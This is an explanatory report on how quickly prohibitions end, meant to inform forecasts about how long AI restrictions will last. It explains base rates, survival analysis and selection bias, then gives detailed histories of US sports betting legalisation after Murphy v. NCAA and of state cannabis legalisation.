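# How quickly prohibited activities become legal: base rates from past cases and what they suggest for AI restrictions

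## What a base rate for legalisation measures

A base rate for legalisation is the frequency, or the speed, with which bans of a given sort have ended. The record includes lotteries, which American states outlawed in the nineteenth century and most now run. Forecasters start from base rates when they have to estimate how long a current ban will last and have little else to go on. That is roughly the position with AI restrictions, the binding or self-imposed limits on building, selling, exporting or using AI systems. Most of these are only a few years old, so any track record has to come from older prohibitions of other things.

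### The outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) divided a forecaster's evidence into two kinds. Singular information concerns the case at hand, and distributional information, or base-rate data, concerns how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot and the author's name are singular information, while the usual sales of novels are distributional. They argued that people lean on singular information even when it is thin. They recommended asking first "how long do such projects usually last?" and only then what might go wrong with the current one. They later called this the outside view, in contrast to the inside view a person takes from within a project. The set of similar cases is called the reference class.

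The standard illustration of a base rate comes from Daniel Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook for a course on decision making in Israeli high schools. After about a year of work, he asked each member to write down how much longer the draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other such teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average, though his own written guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later, and nobody ever used the book.

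Kahneman calls the closeness of that match a fluke and claims only that a well-chosen reference class will put a forecaster in the right region. The 1977 paper also warned that its recommended procedures had not yet been systematically tested. There is firmer evidence that people make the error those procedures were meant to correct. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people were too optimistic about when they would finish their own tasks, and that they based their predictions on plans rather than past experience. The study found no such underestimate for other people's tasks. A campaigner against a ban may therefore expect victory too soon. A detached observer need not make that mistake, but is more likely to focus on this year's bill and overlook earlier bills that failed.

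Choosing the reference class is difficult. A publisher could compare a new book with others by the same author, on the same topic, or of the same general type, and Kahneman and Tversky describe a trade-off among these. A broad class has plenty of cases but may be too mixed to be informative, while a narrow one resembles the case at hand but may not cover the range of possible outcomes. Similarly, someone forecasting a ban on chatbots for children could look to age limits on other products, product bans in general, or prohibitions of every kind. No formula settles the choice, so two sensible forecasters can reach very different estimates.

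### Three clocks and three kinds of legality

How long an activity took to become legal depends on the start and end dates chosen. The chapters below treat an activity as legalised at its first opening, the date on which it first became lawful for ordinary users in a jurisdiction that had banned it. They measure three periods that start or end on that date. Ban age is the time from the start of the ban to the first opening. Challenge time is the time from the first serious organised attempt to lift the ban, such as a lawsuit, petition, bill or ballot measure, to the first opening. Spread time is the time from the first opening until half of the comparable jurisdictions allow the activity.

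For US lotteries, the ban age depends on the starting date. New Hampshire opened the first modern state lottery in 1964, after more than a hundred years of prohibition by the count in Lutter (2011), *The Adoption of Lotteries in the United States, 1964–2007*. Counting instead from 1895, by which time lotteries were illegal throughout the country, gives a ban age of 69 years. Spread time is easier to measure. It was 23 years, from 1964 to 1987, when Kansas and South Dakota brought the number of lottery states to twenty-five. The pace was uneven, as is common when policies spread, with thirteen states having a lottery by 1975, thirty-six by the mid-1990s and forty-two by 2006. Alabama, Alaska, Hawaii, Nevada and Utah still have none.

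Challenge time is the hardest of the three to put a date on. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, reasoned that a state has no real chance of adopting a policy until some state has seriously considered it. Since few records show when serious consideration began, they advised researchers to start counting in the year of the first adoption. That works for studying how a policy spreads, but it doesn't help a forecaster who wants to know how long the first success takes, because it leaves out all the years of effort before that success.

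"Legal" can also mean different things. Under full legality, anyone may take part and any business may supply the activity, subject only to the general law. Under licensed legality, only approved suppliers may operate, on conditions that the state sets. Under non-enforcement, the ban remains law but the authorities don't enforce it, and they can resume enforcement without new legislation. Lotteries returned as state monopolies, an extreme form of licensed legality. In 1964, a New Hampshire resident could lawfully buy a ticket but could not run a rival lottery. Licensed legality counts as a first opening because ordinary users may lawfully take part. Non-enforcement alone does not, although it can end a ban for most practical purposes.

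Even a clear legal change can be dated either to its approval or to the first legal sale. Arkansas voters approved a lottery in November 2008, and the first tickets went on sale in September 2009. In Mississippi, the first sale came about fifteen months after the statute. The choice of date hardly matters for a ban age of a century, but it matters a good deal for a challenge time of three or four years.

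### Six routes out of a ban

A ban can end by any of six routes:

- Court ruling: judges strike the ban down, or hold that it does not cover the activity.
- Statute: a legislature repeals the ban or writes an exception into it.
- Ballot measure: voters approve the change directly.
- Agency decision: a regulator grants permission, rewrites a rule or withdraws an objection, using powers it already has.
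- Non-enforcement: police, prosecutors or regulators stop applying a ban that remains in the law.
- Reclassification: the activity comes under another body of law, as when a bet on an election becomes a tradable financial contract.

Routes to legalisation can combine, as in Arkansas, where voters acted first and the legislature then passed an act to set up the lottery commission. The routes also deserve separate statistical treatment as competing risks, the term for different ways an outcome can occur. Box-Steffensmeier and Sokhey (2010), in *Event History Methods*, give the example of legislators, who may leave office through retirement, scandal, electoral defeat or a run for higher office. The same cause can make one kind of exit more likely and another less likely, and an analyst who lumps all departures together will miss this. Causes could also affect the routes to legalisation differently.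 Strong public support for a ban presumably makes repeal by ballot measure less likely, but it may have no effect on a judge's ruling.

### Hazard rates and unfinished cases

A forecaster who has dated every case in a reference class cannot simply average the durations, because some of the bans are still in force. A ban that has stood for 45 years will last at least that long, but nobody knows how much longer. Statisticians call this a censored case. Medical researchers often face the same problem, because some patients are still alive when a study ends. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) point out in *Survival Analysis Part I* that a censored time always understates the true one.

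Two quantities avoid this difficulty. The survival curve, written S(t), gives the share of bans still in force t years after they began. The hazard rate is the chance that a ban still in force will end in the next year. Berry and Berry applied the hazard rate to lotteries by treating each state in each year as a separate observation and dropping a state from the data once it had adopted a lottery. They noted that in data of this sort, the event being studied may occur in fewer than 5 percent of the observations.

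If the hazard is the same every year, the mathematics is short. Call the hazard λ. The survival curve is then S(t) = exp(−λt), and the average duration is 1/λ. A ban that ended after t years contributes λ·exp(−λt) to the likelihood, the probability of seeing the data that one has. A ban still in force at age t contributes only exp(−λt), because all that anyone knows is that it has lasted this long. Multiply the contributions and take logarithms, and the result is D·ln λ − λT, where D is the number of bans that ended and T is the total number of years that all the bans, ended or not, spent in force. The expression is largest when

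λ = D / T

that is, the number of bans lifted divided by total years at risk. Rodríguez, in *Censoring and The Likelihood Function*, observes that this is simply what demographers mean by a death rate. The forecast follows from it:

P(lifted within t years) = 1 − exp(−λ × t)

### Ten invented bans

In an imaginary set of ten bans, six ended after 4, 8, 11, 15, 22 and 30 years, and four are still in force after 10, 25, 45 and 70 years. The six ended bans lasted 90 years in total and the other four have lasted 150 so far. The total time in force, T, is therefore 240 years, and the rate at which bans end, λ, is 6/240, or 2.5 percent a year.

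Leaving out the four bans still in force would be a mistake, and so would treating them as if they ended today.

| Method | Hazard per year | Average duration | Chance of ending within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the unfinished bans | 6.7% | 15 years | 49% | 81% |
| Pretend they ended today | 4.2% | 24 years | 34% | 65% |
| Count their years but not as endings | 2.5% | 40 years | 22% | 46% |

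Leaving out the bans that are still in force more than doubles the ten-year forecast. This error always makes the forecast too high, because the analyst discards years in which bans stayed in force but keeps every ban that ended.

The corrected figure is still rough. By the usual large-sample formula, the standard error of λ is the square root of D divided by T, here about one percentage point. A 95 percent interval runs from 0.5 to 4.5 percent a year, so the ten-year chance could be anywhere from 5 to 36 percent. Six endings are too few for a much more precise estimate, and they also make the formula itself unreliable.

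The hazard may also not be constant. In *Survival Models*, Rodríguez thinks the constant-hazard curve is probably too simple for most real uses, and the invented data fit that view. All six endings came within the first thirty years of a ban, when the ten bans had a total of 185 years at risk, a rate of about 3.2 percent a year. After thirty years, there were another 55 years at risk and no endings. Older bans may be less likely to end, or this may be luck.

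The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the survival curve without assuming a constant hazard. Each time a ban ends, it recalculates the surviving share using only the bans still under observation. One of the ten bans ends at year 4, leaving 90 percent, and one of the remaining nine ends at year 8, leaving 80 percent. Another ban is only 10 years old now, so it drops out of the count at year 10 and leaves seven. One of those seven ends at year 11, which lowers the surviving share to 69 percent. The curve falls below half at year 22, whereas the constant-hazard formula would put the halfway point at nearly 28 years.

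Some bans may never end, in which case the average duration of all bans has no meaning. Rodríguez gives the example of marriage. Nobody can calculate the mean age at marriage of a whole population, because some people never marry, but one can give the age by which half have married, or consider only those who do marry. Fox's "seven to ten years" was restricted in the same way, since it was true only of the teams that finished. The hazard among cases that eventually end is always higher than the hazard among all cases, so a forecaster has to know which one a published figure describes.

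### Choosing cases because the ban ended

An analyst who drops bans that are still in force does so after collecting the data, and can undo the mistake. Selection on the outcome happens earlier, when the analyst chooses cases because the result of interest occurred in them.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from political science. Scholars trying to explain rapid economic growth had studied countries that grew fast, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept labour under tight control, and many scholars concluded that this helped growth. When Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on a four-point scale of labour repression, the relationship disappeared, because repression was just as common in countries that grew slowly. She also showed that choosing countries by region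 can create the same false impression, because East Asia as a whole grew unusually fast.

The following chapters cover sports betting, cannabis, online poker, cryptocurrency and election markets because the law on them changed. Since this sample was selected on the outcome, it can't be used alone to estimate how likely a ban is to end. It is like the top row of the table above, except that the missing 150 years appear nowhere in the data and no formula can recover them. Geddes allows that such a sample can still account for differences among the cases inside it, so the five cases can show which routes were faster and how long the first opening took where one came.

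Each of the five also includes places that have kept the ban, such as a state that still forbids online poker, which counts as a censored case. These places make estimates of spread time much more reliable, but they don't help estimate the time to the first opening, because a ban that was never lifted anywhere would not be among the five.

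## Sports betting after Murphy v. NCAA

Sports betting has the clearest dates of the five histories. For a quarter of a century, a federal statute stopped most states from legalising it, until the Supreme Court struck the statute down in Murphy v. NCAA. Most states opened legal markets within a few years. States have lifted their own bans through legislation, popular votes and, in some places, agreements with Native American tribes.

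### A federal ban on giving permission

The federal ban was the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992, or PASPA. It forbade any state to run, license or "authorize by law or compact" betting on sporting events, and forbade anyone to run a betting business under such a state law, but it did not make sports betting itself a federal crime. The Attorney General and the sports leagues could sue to stop violations. Nearly every state already prohibited sports betting under its own laws, and the Wire Act of 1961 covered bets sent across state lines.

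PASPA exempted the sports betting that four states already allowed. Nevada kept its full casino betting, while Delaware, Oregon and Montana kept limited forms, mainly sports lotteries and parlay cards, on which a bettor has to get several results right (USAFacts, *How much revenue does sports betting generate?*, 2026). PASPA also let New Jersey legalise sports betting in Atlantic City if it acted within a year, but the state did not.

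PASPA became law on 28 October 1992 and the first new legal market opened in June 2018, so the ban lasted a little under 26 years. A count for New Jersey alone could start in 1897, when a constitutional amendment barred all gambling in the state, and would give 121 years. The shorter figure is the relevant one for estimating how long federal restrictions last.

### New Jersey's challenge

By 2011 Atlantic City's casinos faced stiff competition from newer ones in nearby states. That November, New Jersey voters approved an amendment allowing the legislature to legalise sports betting, which it did for casinos and racetracks in 2012. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) and the major professional leagues sued.

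The state's main defence was that PASPA was unconstitutional because it stopped a state from changing its own laws. A federal district court rejected the argument in 2013, and so did a divided panel of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. But the panel also said that PASPA did not require the states "to lift a finger", and that a state could still repeal its old prohibitions, because repealing a ban is different from authorising the activity.

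The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and New Jersey acted on the panel's reasoning. In 2014 it repealed its prohibitions on sports betting, but only for people aged 21 or over betting at racetracks and Atlantic City casinos. The repeal excluded bets on New Jersey college teams and on college events held in the state. The leagues sued again and won in the district court in 2014, before a Third Circuit panel in 2015 and before the full Third Circuit in 2016. The full court held that such a selective repeal amounted to authorisation.

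By then New Jersey had been losing in court for three and a half years. In May 2017 the federal government advised the Supreme Court not to take the second case. The justices agreed to hear it a month later, heard arguments in December and ruled for the state on 14 May 2018. Delaware took the first full-scale bets on 5 June, and New Jersey followed on 14 June.

Challenge time was therefore six years and seven months counted from the 2011 referendum, or about nine years counted from 2009, when the Third Circuit stopped Delaware from adding single-game bets to its exempt lottery. When a ban ends by court ruling, earlier losses are little help in predicting the final outcome. A forecast based on the court results would have rated legalization less likely every year until June 2017.

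### Why the whole statute fell

In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court first considered what PASPA meant by authorising sports betting. New Jersey argued that repealing a betting ban, even partially, counts as authorisation. That reading put the state's own 2014 law in breach of PASPA, but it also made PASPA look more like an order to state legislatures. The leagues replied that authorising takes a positive act, and that the 2014 law was one because it empowered a chosen group of businesses. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, agreed with New Jersey. He reasoned that nearly all states prohibited sports betting when PASPA passed in 1992, so a repeal gives people a right they previously lacked. This rejected the distinction between repeal and authorisation that the Third Circuit had drawn in 2013, and left the Court to decide whether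 PASPA was constitutional.

The Constitution lists the powers of Congress, and they do not include issuing orders to state legislatures. Congress may regulate people and businesses, but it may not make the states do the regulating, a limit lawyers call the anti-commandeering rule. The Court had used the rule in 1992 against a law that ordered states to regulate radioactive waste, and in 1997 against one that made local officers run background checks on handgun buyers. The leagues argued that those laws had commanded the states to act, whereas PASPA only told them what not to do. Alito called the distinction empty because, in his view, Congress controls a legislature as much by forbidding it to change a law as by ordering it to pass one.

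The leagues also appealed to preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. Alito answered that a federal law preempts state law only if it gives private actors rights, or imposes duties on them, that states must respect. PASPA's ban on state authorisation did neither. Seven of the nine justices agreed that the ban was unconstitutional.

The Court also had to decide whether PASPA's other clauses, which dealt with state-run betting, private operators and advertising, could survive. American courts normally keep whatever parts of a statute can stand alone. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), describes this as a strong presumption. Six justices nevertheless struck down the whole act because they thought Congress would not have wanted the other clauses alone. With the clause on state-run betting in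 force, a state could have licensed private casinos to take bets but could not have run a sports lottery. The clause on private operators applied only to betting under a state law, so it would not have covered betting in a state that had repealed its ban. The advertising clause would have outlawed advertisements for a lawful business.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented and would have kept the clauses on state-run and private betting. If a majority had agreed with her, states could have dropped their prohibitions, but nobody could have run a bookmaking business under a state law, and the licensed markets that followed could hardly have existed.

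Congress can still ban sports betting directly. A direct ban would have been much harder to attack on these grounds, but would have needed federal investigators and prosecutors. PASPA avoided that expense by leaving prohibition to the states, which is the feature the Court objected to. So the ruling is weak evidence about how long federal restrictions that apply directly to people and companies will last.

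### Counting the states

The ruling freed every state to act on the same day, so the counts share a starting point. The table shows the number of states where people could place a legal bet by the end of each year, and the number where they could do so online from anywhere in the state. States are counted from their first legal bets, which can come long after approval. Missouri's voters approved betting in November 2024, and the first bets came on 1 December 2025. The online dates come from *Sports Betting States*, a tracker run by the industry news site Legal Sports Report. The totals exclude Washington, D.C., which has had online betting since May 2020.

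| Year | Legal betting of any kind began in | Total | Statewide online betting began in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2018 | Nevada | 1 | Nevada | 1 |
| 2018 | Delaware, New Jersey, Mississippi, West Virginia, New Mexico, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island | 8 | New Jersey, West Virginia | 3 |
| 2019 | Arkansas, New York, Iowa, Oregon, Indiana, New Hampshire | 14 | Pennsylvania, Iowa, Rhode Island, Indiana, Oregon, New Hampshire | 9 |
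| 2020 | Illinois, Michigan, Montana, Colorado, Tennessee | 19 | Colorado, Illinois, Tennessee | 12 |
| 2021 | Virginia, North Carolina, Wyoming, Arizona, South Dakota, Washington, Connecticut, Louisiana, Wisconsin, Maryland, North Dakota | 30 | Virginia, Michigan, Wyoming, Arizona, Connecticut | 17 |
| 2022 | Kansas | 31 | New York, Louisiana, Arkansas, Kansas, Maryland | 22 |
| 2023 | Ohio, Massachusetts, Nebraska, Kentucky, Maine, Florida | 37 | Ohio, Massachusetts, Kentucky, Maine, Florida | 27 |
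| 2024 | Vermont | 38 | Delaware, Vermont, North Carolina | 30 |
| 2025 | Missouri | 39 | Missouri | 31 |
| 2026 | none | 39 | none | 31 |

A few tribal casinos opened their betting counters with little publicity, so the 2021 total could be off by one. Later totals match outside counts. *The Madness of Multiple Entries in March Madness* (2024), a paper on betting pools, cites a map from the American Gaming Association, the casino industry's trade body, that listed 37 states on 7 November 2023.

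Sports betting of any kind reached 25 states, half the total, on 9 September 2021, when Arizona, South Dakota and Washington all started. Its spread time was three years and three months from Delaware's first bets. Statewide online betting reached its 25th state, Kentucky, on 28 September 2023, five years and two months after New Jersey's first app. Excluding Nevada, which never had the ban, moves each date by only a few weeks.

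Lotteries took 23 years to spread as far as sports betting did in three. PASPA itself accounts for part of the gap. Congress passed it because it expected states to start legalising sports betting in the 1990s, so by 2018 the statute had probably been holding back some states that would otherwise have legalised it one at a time. The three-year figure is therefore a fair guide to how quickly an activity spreads when a higher authority lifts a ban everywhere at once, but a poor one when each jurisdiction has to lift its own ban.

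The pace has since slowed. Twenty-nine states opened betting markets in the first four years and nine in the next five. Dorson (2025) noted in *Legislative Lookback* that 2025 was the first year since the ruling in which no state legalised sports betting.

Published counts of states with legal sports betting vary by one or two, mostly because definitions differ. Legal Sports Report gives 38 in its summary but lists 39 in its table. Dorson counts 40 but names 11 states without legal betting, which leaves 39, so the fortieth is probably Washington, D.C. The closest thing to an official count is 41, the number of states that USAFacts says reported sports betting tax revenue to the Census Bureau in 2025. The bureau's category also covers some horse racing, so it includes California, where sports betting is not legal. It omits Oregon, which has legal betting but reports no figures to the bureau.

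The best figures for December 2026 are 39 states with some legal betting and 31 with statewide online betting. Legal Sports Report also counts 31 online states, though its table marks Washington and Wisconsin as online too. Washington's apps work only at tribal sites. Counting Wisconsin, which passed a law in April 2026 to allow mobile betting through the tribes, gives a total of 32. But the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Bet Locally* explains that nobody can legally place a remote bet there until the state and the tribes have negotiated new terms and federal regulators have approved them. The law is also being challenged in court, with arguments due in April 2027, according to *Eight Wisconsin tribes join defense of mobile sports betting law* (Oxendine, 2026). CBS Sports' *U.S. sports betting* (2026) gave an online total of 30 in May 2026, the correct number before Missouri opened.

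### What made adoption quick

DraftKings and FanDuel were ready for sports betting before the ruling because they already had apps and customers from daily fantasy sports, in which people pay to enter contests scored on real athletes' performances. *Online Gambling Policy Effects on Tax Revenue and Irresponsible Gambling* (2025) notes that these contests had been legal in nearly all states since before 2018. By 2023 the two companies held about 72 percent of the sports betting market by revenue.

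Legislators wanted the tax revenue from sports betting. *Gambling with State Budgets* (Coombs, Madonia and colleagues, 2026) notes that new tax revenue is a common justification for legalising controversial markets, and warns that some of it may come at the expense of state lottery sales. According to USAFacts, states collected $2.99 billion from sports betting in 2024. New York raised about $1.2 billion in the year to September 2025, while most states raised far less. The Manhattan Institute's *A Bad Bet* treats the revenue as disappointing and argues that states should set betting taxes to reduce harm.

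Legalisation in neighbouring states also mattered, because a state that keeps its ban still has residents who drive across the border to bet, and it collects nothing from them. Berry and Berry found that states were also more likely to adopt a lottery once their neighbours had. Supporters of legal betting could also argue that people were betting anyway. Alito's opinion records their claim that legal betting would weaken illegal bookmakers, many of them tied to organised crime.

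These are largely the reasons supporters gave, and most of them apply in every state. They help explain why the average state moved quickly, but not why Kansas began legal sports betting in 2022 and Georgia has not. The obstacles explain that difference better.

### The eleven holdouts

Eleven states have no legal sports betting: Alabama, Alaska, California, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Minnesota, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Texas and Utah. They include the two most populous states. People in all eleven can still trade sports contracts on prediction markets, whose operators claim that federal law protects them.

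In California, Oklahoma and Minnesota, the main obstacle to legal sports betting is the tribes' gambling rights. The Indian Gaming Regulatory Act of 1988 lets a tribe offer casino-style gambling under a compact, an agreement with the state that the federal government reviews. Many compacts give tribes exclusive rights to certain kinds of gambling, so a state cannot easily license outside bookmakers without the tribes' consent. In November 2022 Californians rejected two rival measures. Proposition 26 would have allowed betting in person at tribal casinos and racetracks, and about a third of voters supported it. Proposition 27, backed by online companies, would have allowed betting by phone, and less than a fifth supported it. The campaigns together spent more than $400 million. The tribes have said they will not try again before 2028.

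Oklahoma's governor, Kevin Stitt, has argued for years with the state's tribes over who should control sports betting. In Minnesota, a 2025 bill was the first to satisfy the tribes, the racetracks and the charities that run gambling there, but the state still has not legalized sports betting.

Tribal compacts can also open a market without a new state gambling law. Tribal casinos in New Mexico, North Dakota, Washington and Wisconsin took bets under existing or amended compacts. Some states therefore get legal betting long before their legislatures would have voted for it, though usually only on tribal land.

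Some other states would have to amend their constitutions to legalize sports betting. In Texas, that takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and then a popular vote. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who controls the Senate's agenda, has refused to bring the issue forward without the support of a majority of Republican senators. Georgia came close in 2021, until Senate Democrats withdrew their votes in a dispute over voting rights, and Dorson reports that it has not been close since. In Hawaii, which has no legal gambling, both chambers unexpectedly advanced a betting bill in 2025 over the objections of state agencies, but it died when negotiators could not agree on a final text. Nobody introduced a bill in Utah or Idaho that year.

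Some of these obstacles are likely to last longer than others. A dispute over a tribal compact can end with one deal, as Minnesota's nearly did. Utah has never had a lottery or a serious campaign for sports betting, and such a campaign seems unlikely soon.

### Nebraska's vote in 2026

Nebraska has allowed sports betting at its racetrack casinos since 2023. In November 2026 its voters rejected two measures that both had to pass for online betting to become legal. Measure 440, which would have amended the state constitution, lost by about 55 percent to 45, and Measure 441, which would have set up the regulatory system, lost by about 54 to 46 (Hong 2026, *Nebraska voters block measures to legalize online sports betting*). Gambling companies had spent $22.5 million on the campaign, including $10.4 million each from DraftKings and FanDuel.

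Supporters said that Nebraskans were already placing mobile bets in nearby states, and promised to send 70 percent of the tax proceeds to property tax relief. A forecast they commissioned put the extra state revenue at nearly $87 million over five years. Opponents compared that with property taxes of roughly $25 billion over the same period. The forecast revenue is about a third of one percent of that total.

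Ballot measures have become a difficult route for online betting. Missouri's passed in 2024 by fewer than 3,000 votes out of almost three million, after DraftKings and FanDuel had paid for most of the campaign there too. Three Indiana counties rejected a casino on the same day as Nebraska's vote (Tupikova 2026, *Nebraska Rejects Online Sports Betting, Indiana Casino Vote Fails*). California's online measure lost by more than four to one, too wide a margin to blame on bad luck, so money and a ready industry do not guarantee a win.

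### Tighter rules and no repeal

States that have legalised betting are taxing and restricting it more heavily. Ohio doubled its tax on betting companies' revenue to 20 percent in 2023. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, lists later increases in Maryland, which went from 15 to 20 percent in 2025, and in Illinois, which now takes up to 40 percent from the largest operators and charges 25 or 50 cents per bet.

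Limits on particular bets have followed scandals over proposition bets, which are wagers on events within a game, such as how many points one player scores. The basketball player Jontay Porter received a lifetime ban in 2024 for his part in a scheme that used such bets. The Independent's guide to state laws lists Iowa, Kansas and Maryland among the states that prohibit proposition bets on college athletes. Rotstein (2026) reported in *EndGame* that in May 2026 Colorado's legislature sent the governor a bill against credit card deposits and push notifications.

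Research on harm has given the restrictions some support. Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2024), in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, compared consumers' credit records in states that legalised betting at different times. Creditworthiness fell in states with legal betting, especially where people could bet online.

Representative Paul Tonko's SAFE Bet Act would require states to get federal approval before allowing sports betting. Because Congress can regulate betting companies directly, such a law could survive the objection that led the Supreme Court to strike down PASPA. It would be the closest thing to a new national ban, at least until states received approval, but the bill has stalled. A separate federal tax change, passed in 2025, limits the deduction for gambling losses to 90 percent of the amount lost.

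No state has repealed legal sports betting. Florida came closest to a reversal. The Seminole Tribe launched its betting app there under a new compact on 1 November 2021, and a lawsuit halted it on 4 December. Foley & Lardner's *Online Sports Betting Tracker* (2026) dates its return to legality to 30 June 2023, when a federal appeals court ruled for the tribe. The other states that have opened betting markets since 2018 have had about 220 state-years of legal betting without a return to prohibition. But the oldest of these markets is only eight years old, and the backlash is more recent.

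## Cannabis: state legalisation and federal delay

Congress banned cannabis directly, as it could have done with sports betting but chose not to. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 makes it a federal crime to grow, sell or possess marijuana, as federal law calls the drug, so no state can make it fully legal. But under the anti-commandeering rule that undid PASPA, Congress cannot make a state keep its own ban. State and local police make nearly all marijuana arrests, so when a state repeals its ban, most enforcement there ends. Since 1996 most states have repealed their bans, at least for medical use, while the federal ban hardly changed until April 2026.

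### Medical laws since 1996

California outlawed cannabis in 1913. In 1972 its voters rejected, by about two to one, a measure to end penalties for personal use. The later campaign for medical use moved faster. San Francisco's voters endorsed medical use in 1991, and the state legislature passed medical bills in 1994 and 1995, but Governor Pete Wilson vetoed both. Campaigners then collected signatures for Proposition 215, which won about 56 percent of the vote on 5 November 1996. It protected patients with a doctor's recommendation, and their caregivers, from state prosecution for possessing or growing the plant, but it did not set up licensed shops.

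The table dates each state by the year it approved its law, because users can usually possess cannabis legally within weeks or months of approval, even if shops take years to open. For sports betting, the first legal bet was the better date, because nobody can bet legally without a legal bookmaker. The table leaves out states that allow only products very low in THC, the main intoxicating compound.

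| Year | Medical use approved by voters | Medical use approved by legislature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | California | | 1 |
| 1998 | Alaska, Oregon, Washington | | 4 |
| 1999 | Maine | | 5 |
| 2000 | Colorado, Nevada | Hawaii | 8 |
| 2004 | Montana | Vermont | 10 |
| 2006 | | Rhode Island | 11 |
| 2007 | | New Mexico | 12 |
| 2008 | Michigan | | 13 |
| 2010 | Arizona | New Jersey | 15 |
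| 2011 | | Delaware | 16 |
| 2012 | Massachusetts | Connecticut | 18 |
| 2013 | | Illinois, New Hampshire | 20 |
| 2014 | | Maryland, Minnesota, New York | 23 |
| 2016 | Arkansas, Florida, North Dakota | Louisiana, Ohio, Pennsylvania | 29 |
| 2017 | | West Virginia | 30 |
| 2018 | Missouri, Oklahoma, Utah | | 33 |
| 2020 | South Dakota | Virginia | 35 |
| 2021 | | Alabama | 36 |
| 2022 | | Mississippi | 37 |
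| 2023 | | Kentucky | 38 |
| 2024 | Nebraska | | 39 |

The federal government counted forty states in the Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) April 2026 order, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026). The fortieth is probably Texas, which widened its low-THC programme in 2025. Louisiana and Virginia are also hard to date, because each loosened a narrow law in stages.

Half the states had legalised medical use by the spring of 2016, nineteen and a half years after the first. Lotteries took a similar time, 23 years, while sports betting spread about six times as fast. Voters approved seven of the first eight medical laws, but the totals are now 19 by ballot and 20 by statute. Legislatures later replaced some of the ballot measures with their own laws. Mississippi's voters approved medical use in 2020, the state's supreme court threw the measure out over its signature rules, and the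 legislature passed its own law in 2022. Utah's legislature replaced the voters' measure with a tighter one within a month of the vote.

### Adult use since 2012

Colorado and Washington voted to legalise cannabis for any adult in November 2012, and possession became lawful in both states that December. Shops opened in 2014.

| Year | Adult use approved by voters | Adult use approved by legislature | Total |
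|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Colorado, Washington | | 2 |
| 2014 | Alaska, Oregon | | 4 |
| 2016 | California, Maine, Massachusetts, Nevada | | 8 |
| 2018 | Michigan | Vermont | 10 |
| 2019 | | Illinois | 11 |
| 2020 | Arizona, Montana, New Jersey | | 14 |
| 2021 | | Connecticut, New Mexico, New York, Virginia | 18 |
| 2022 | Maryland, Missouri | Rhode Island | 21 |
| 2023 | Ohio | Delaware, Minnesota | 24 |
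| 2024–25 | none | none | 24 |

By the end of 2025, thirteen years after the first state legalised adult use, 24 states had done so, one short of half. The time adult-use legalisation takes to reach half the states is therefore censored, meaning that it can't yet be measured in full. It could still be shorter than the figure for medical use, but only if another state legalises soon.

Ballot measures account for 15 of the 24 laws, including the first eight. Citizens in about half the states can put a measure on the ballot themselves, which let campaigners bypass politicians who thought the subject too risky. Public opinion had shifted far enough by the time the first measures passed. Gallup found that support for legal marijuana rose from 12 percent of Americans in 1969 to 25 percent in 1995 and 50 percent in 2011. Vermont's legislature was the first to legalise without a public vote, in January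 2018.

Legalising by ballot has since become much harder. From 2012 to 2020 voters approved 13 of 17 statewide adult-use measures, counting one in South Dakota that a court later struck down. From 2022 to 2024 they approved three of ten. Florida's measure won 56 percent in 2024 but failed because amendments there need 60. Most of the states willing and able to legalise by ballot had already done so, and many of the later votes took place in Arkansas, Oklahoma and the Dakotas. A later chapter covers the 2026 votes in Massachusetts, on undoing legalisation, and in Idaho, on preventing it, along with other bans and reversals.

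The formula from the first chapter divides bans lifted by years at risk. From 2013 to 2025, states that still banned adult use lifted 22 bans over 500 state-years at risk, a hazard of 4.4 percent a year. From 1997 to 2025, states lifted 38 medical bans over 913 state-years, a hazard of 4.2 percent. The two campaigns, sixteen years apart, ended bans at almost the same average rate.

The adult-use average combines three quite different periods. About 3 percent of the remaining states legalised each year through 2019, nearly 10 percent each year from 2020 to 2023, and none in 2024 or 2025. Had the 10 percent rate continued, the expected number of new states in those last two years would have been about five, and the chance of none would have been less than 1 percent. Probably the remaining states differ from the ones that moved first and the political mood has also turned, but the counts alone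 can't separate the two effects.

### One petition, twenty-two years

Federal prohibition began with the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937, which taxed transfers to unregistered buyers at $100 an ounce, far above the price of the drug, and imposed prison terms for evasion, rather than banning cannabis outright. The Supreme Court effectively disabled the act in 1969 because paying the tax meant admitting to a state crime. The next year Congress replaced it with the Controlled Substances Act, which sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no currently accepted medical use, and doctors cannot prescribe them. Congress put marijuana in Schedule I pending a report from a national commission. In March 1972 the commission recommended ending criminal penalties for personal possession, but President Nixon rejected the advice.

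In May 1972 the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) petitioned to move marijuana to a lower schedule. The government refused to consider the petition on its merits, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sent the case back to the government in 1974, 1977 and 1980. Hearings began in 1986, and in 1988 the DEA's administrative law judge, Francis Young, recommended Schedule II. The DEA's administrator overruled him in 1989. The court asked for a better explanation in 1991, a new administrator refused again in 1992, and the court accepted that refusal in February 1994. The DEA denied later petitions in 2001, 2011 and 2016.

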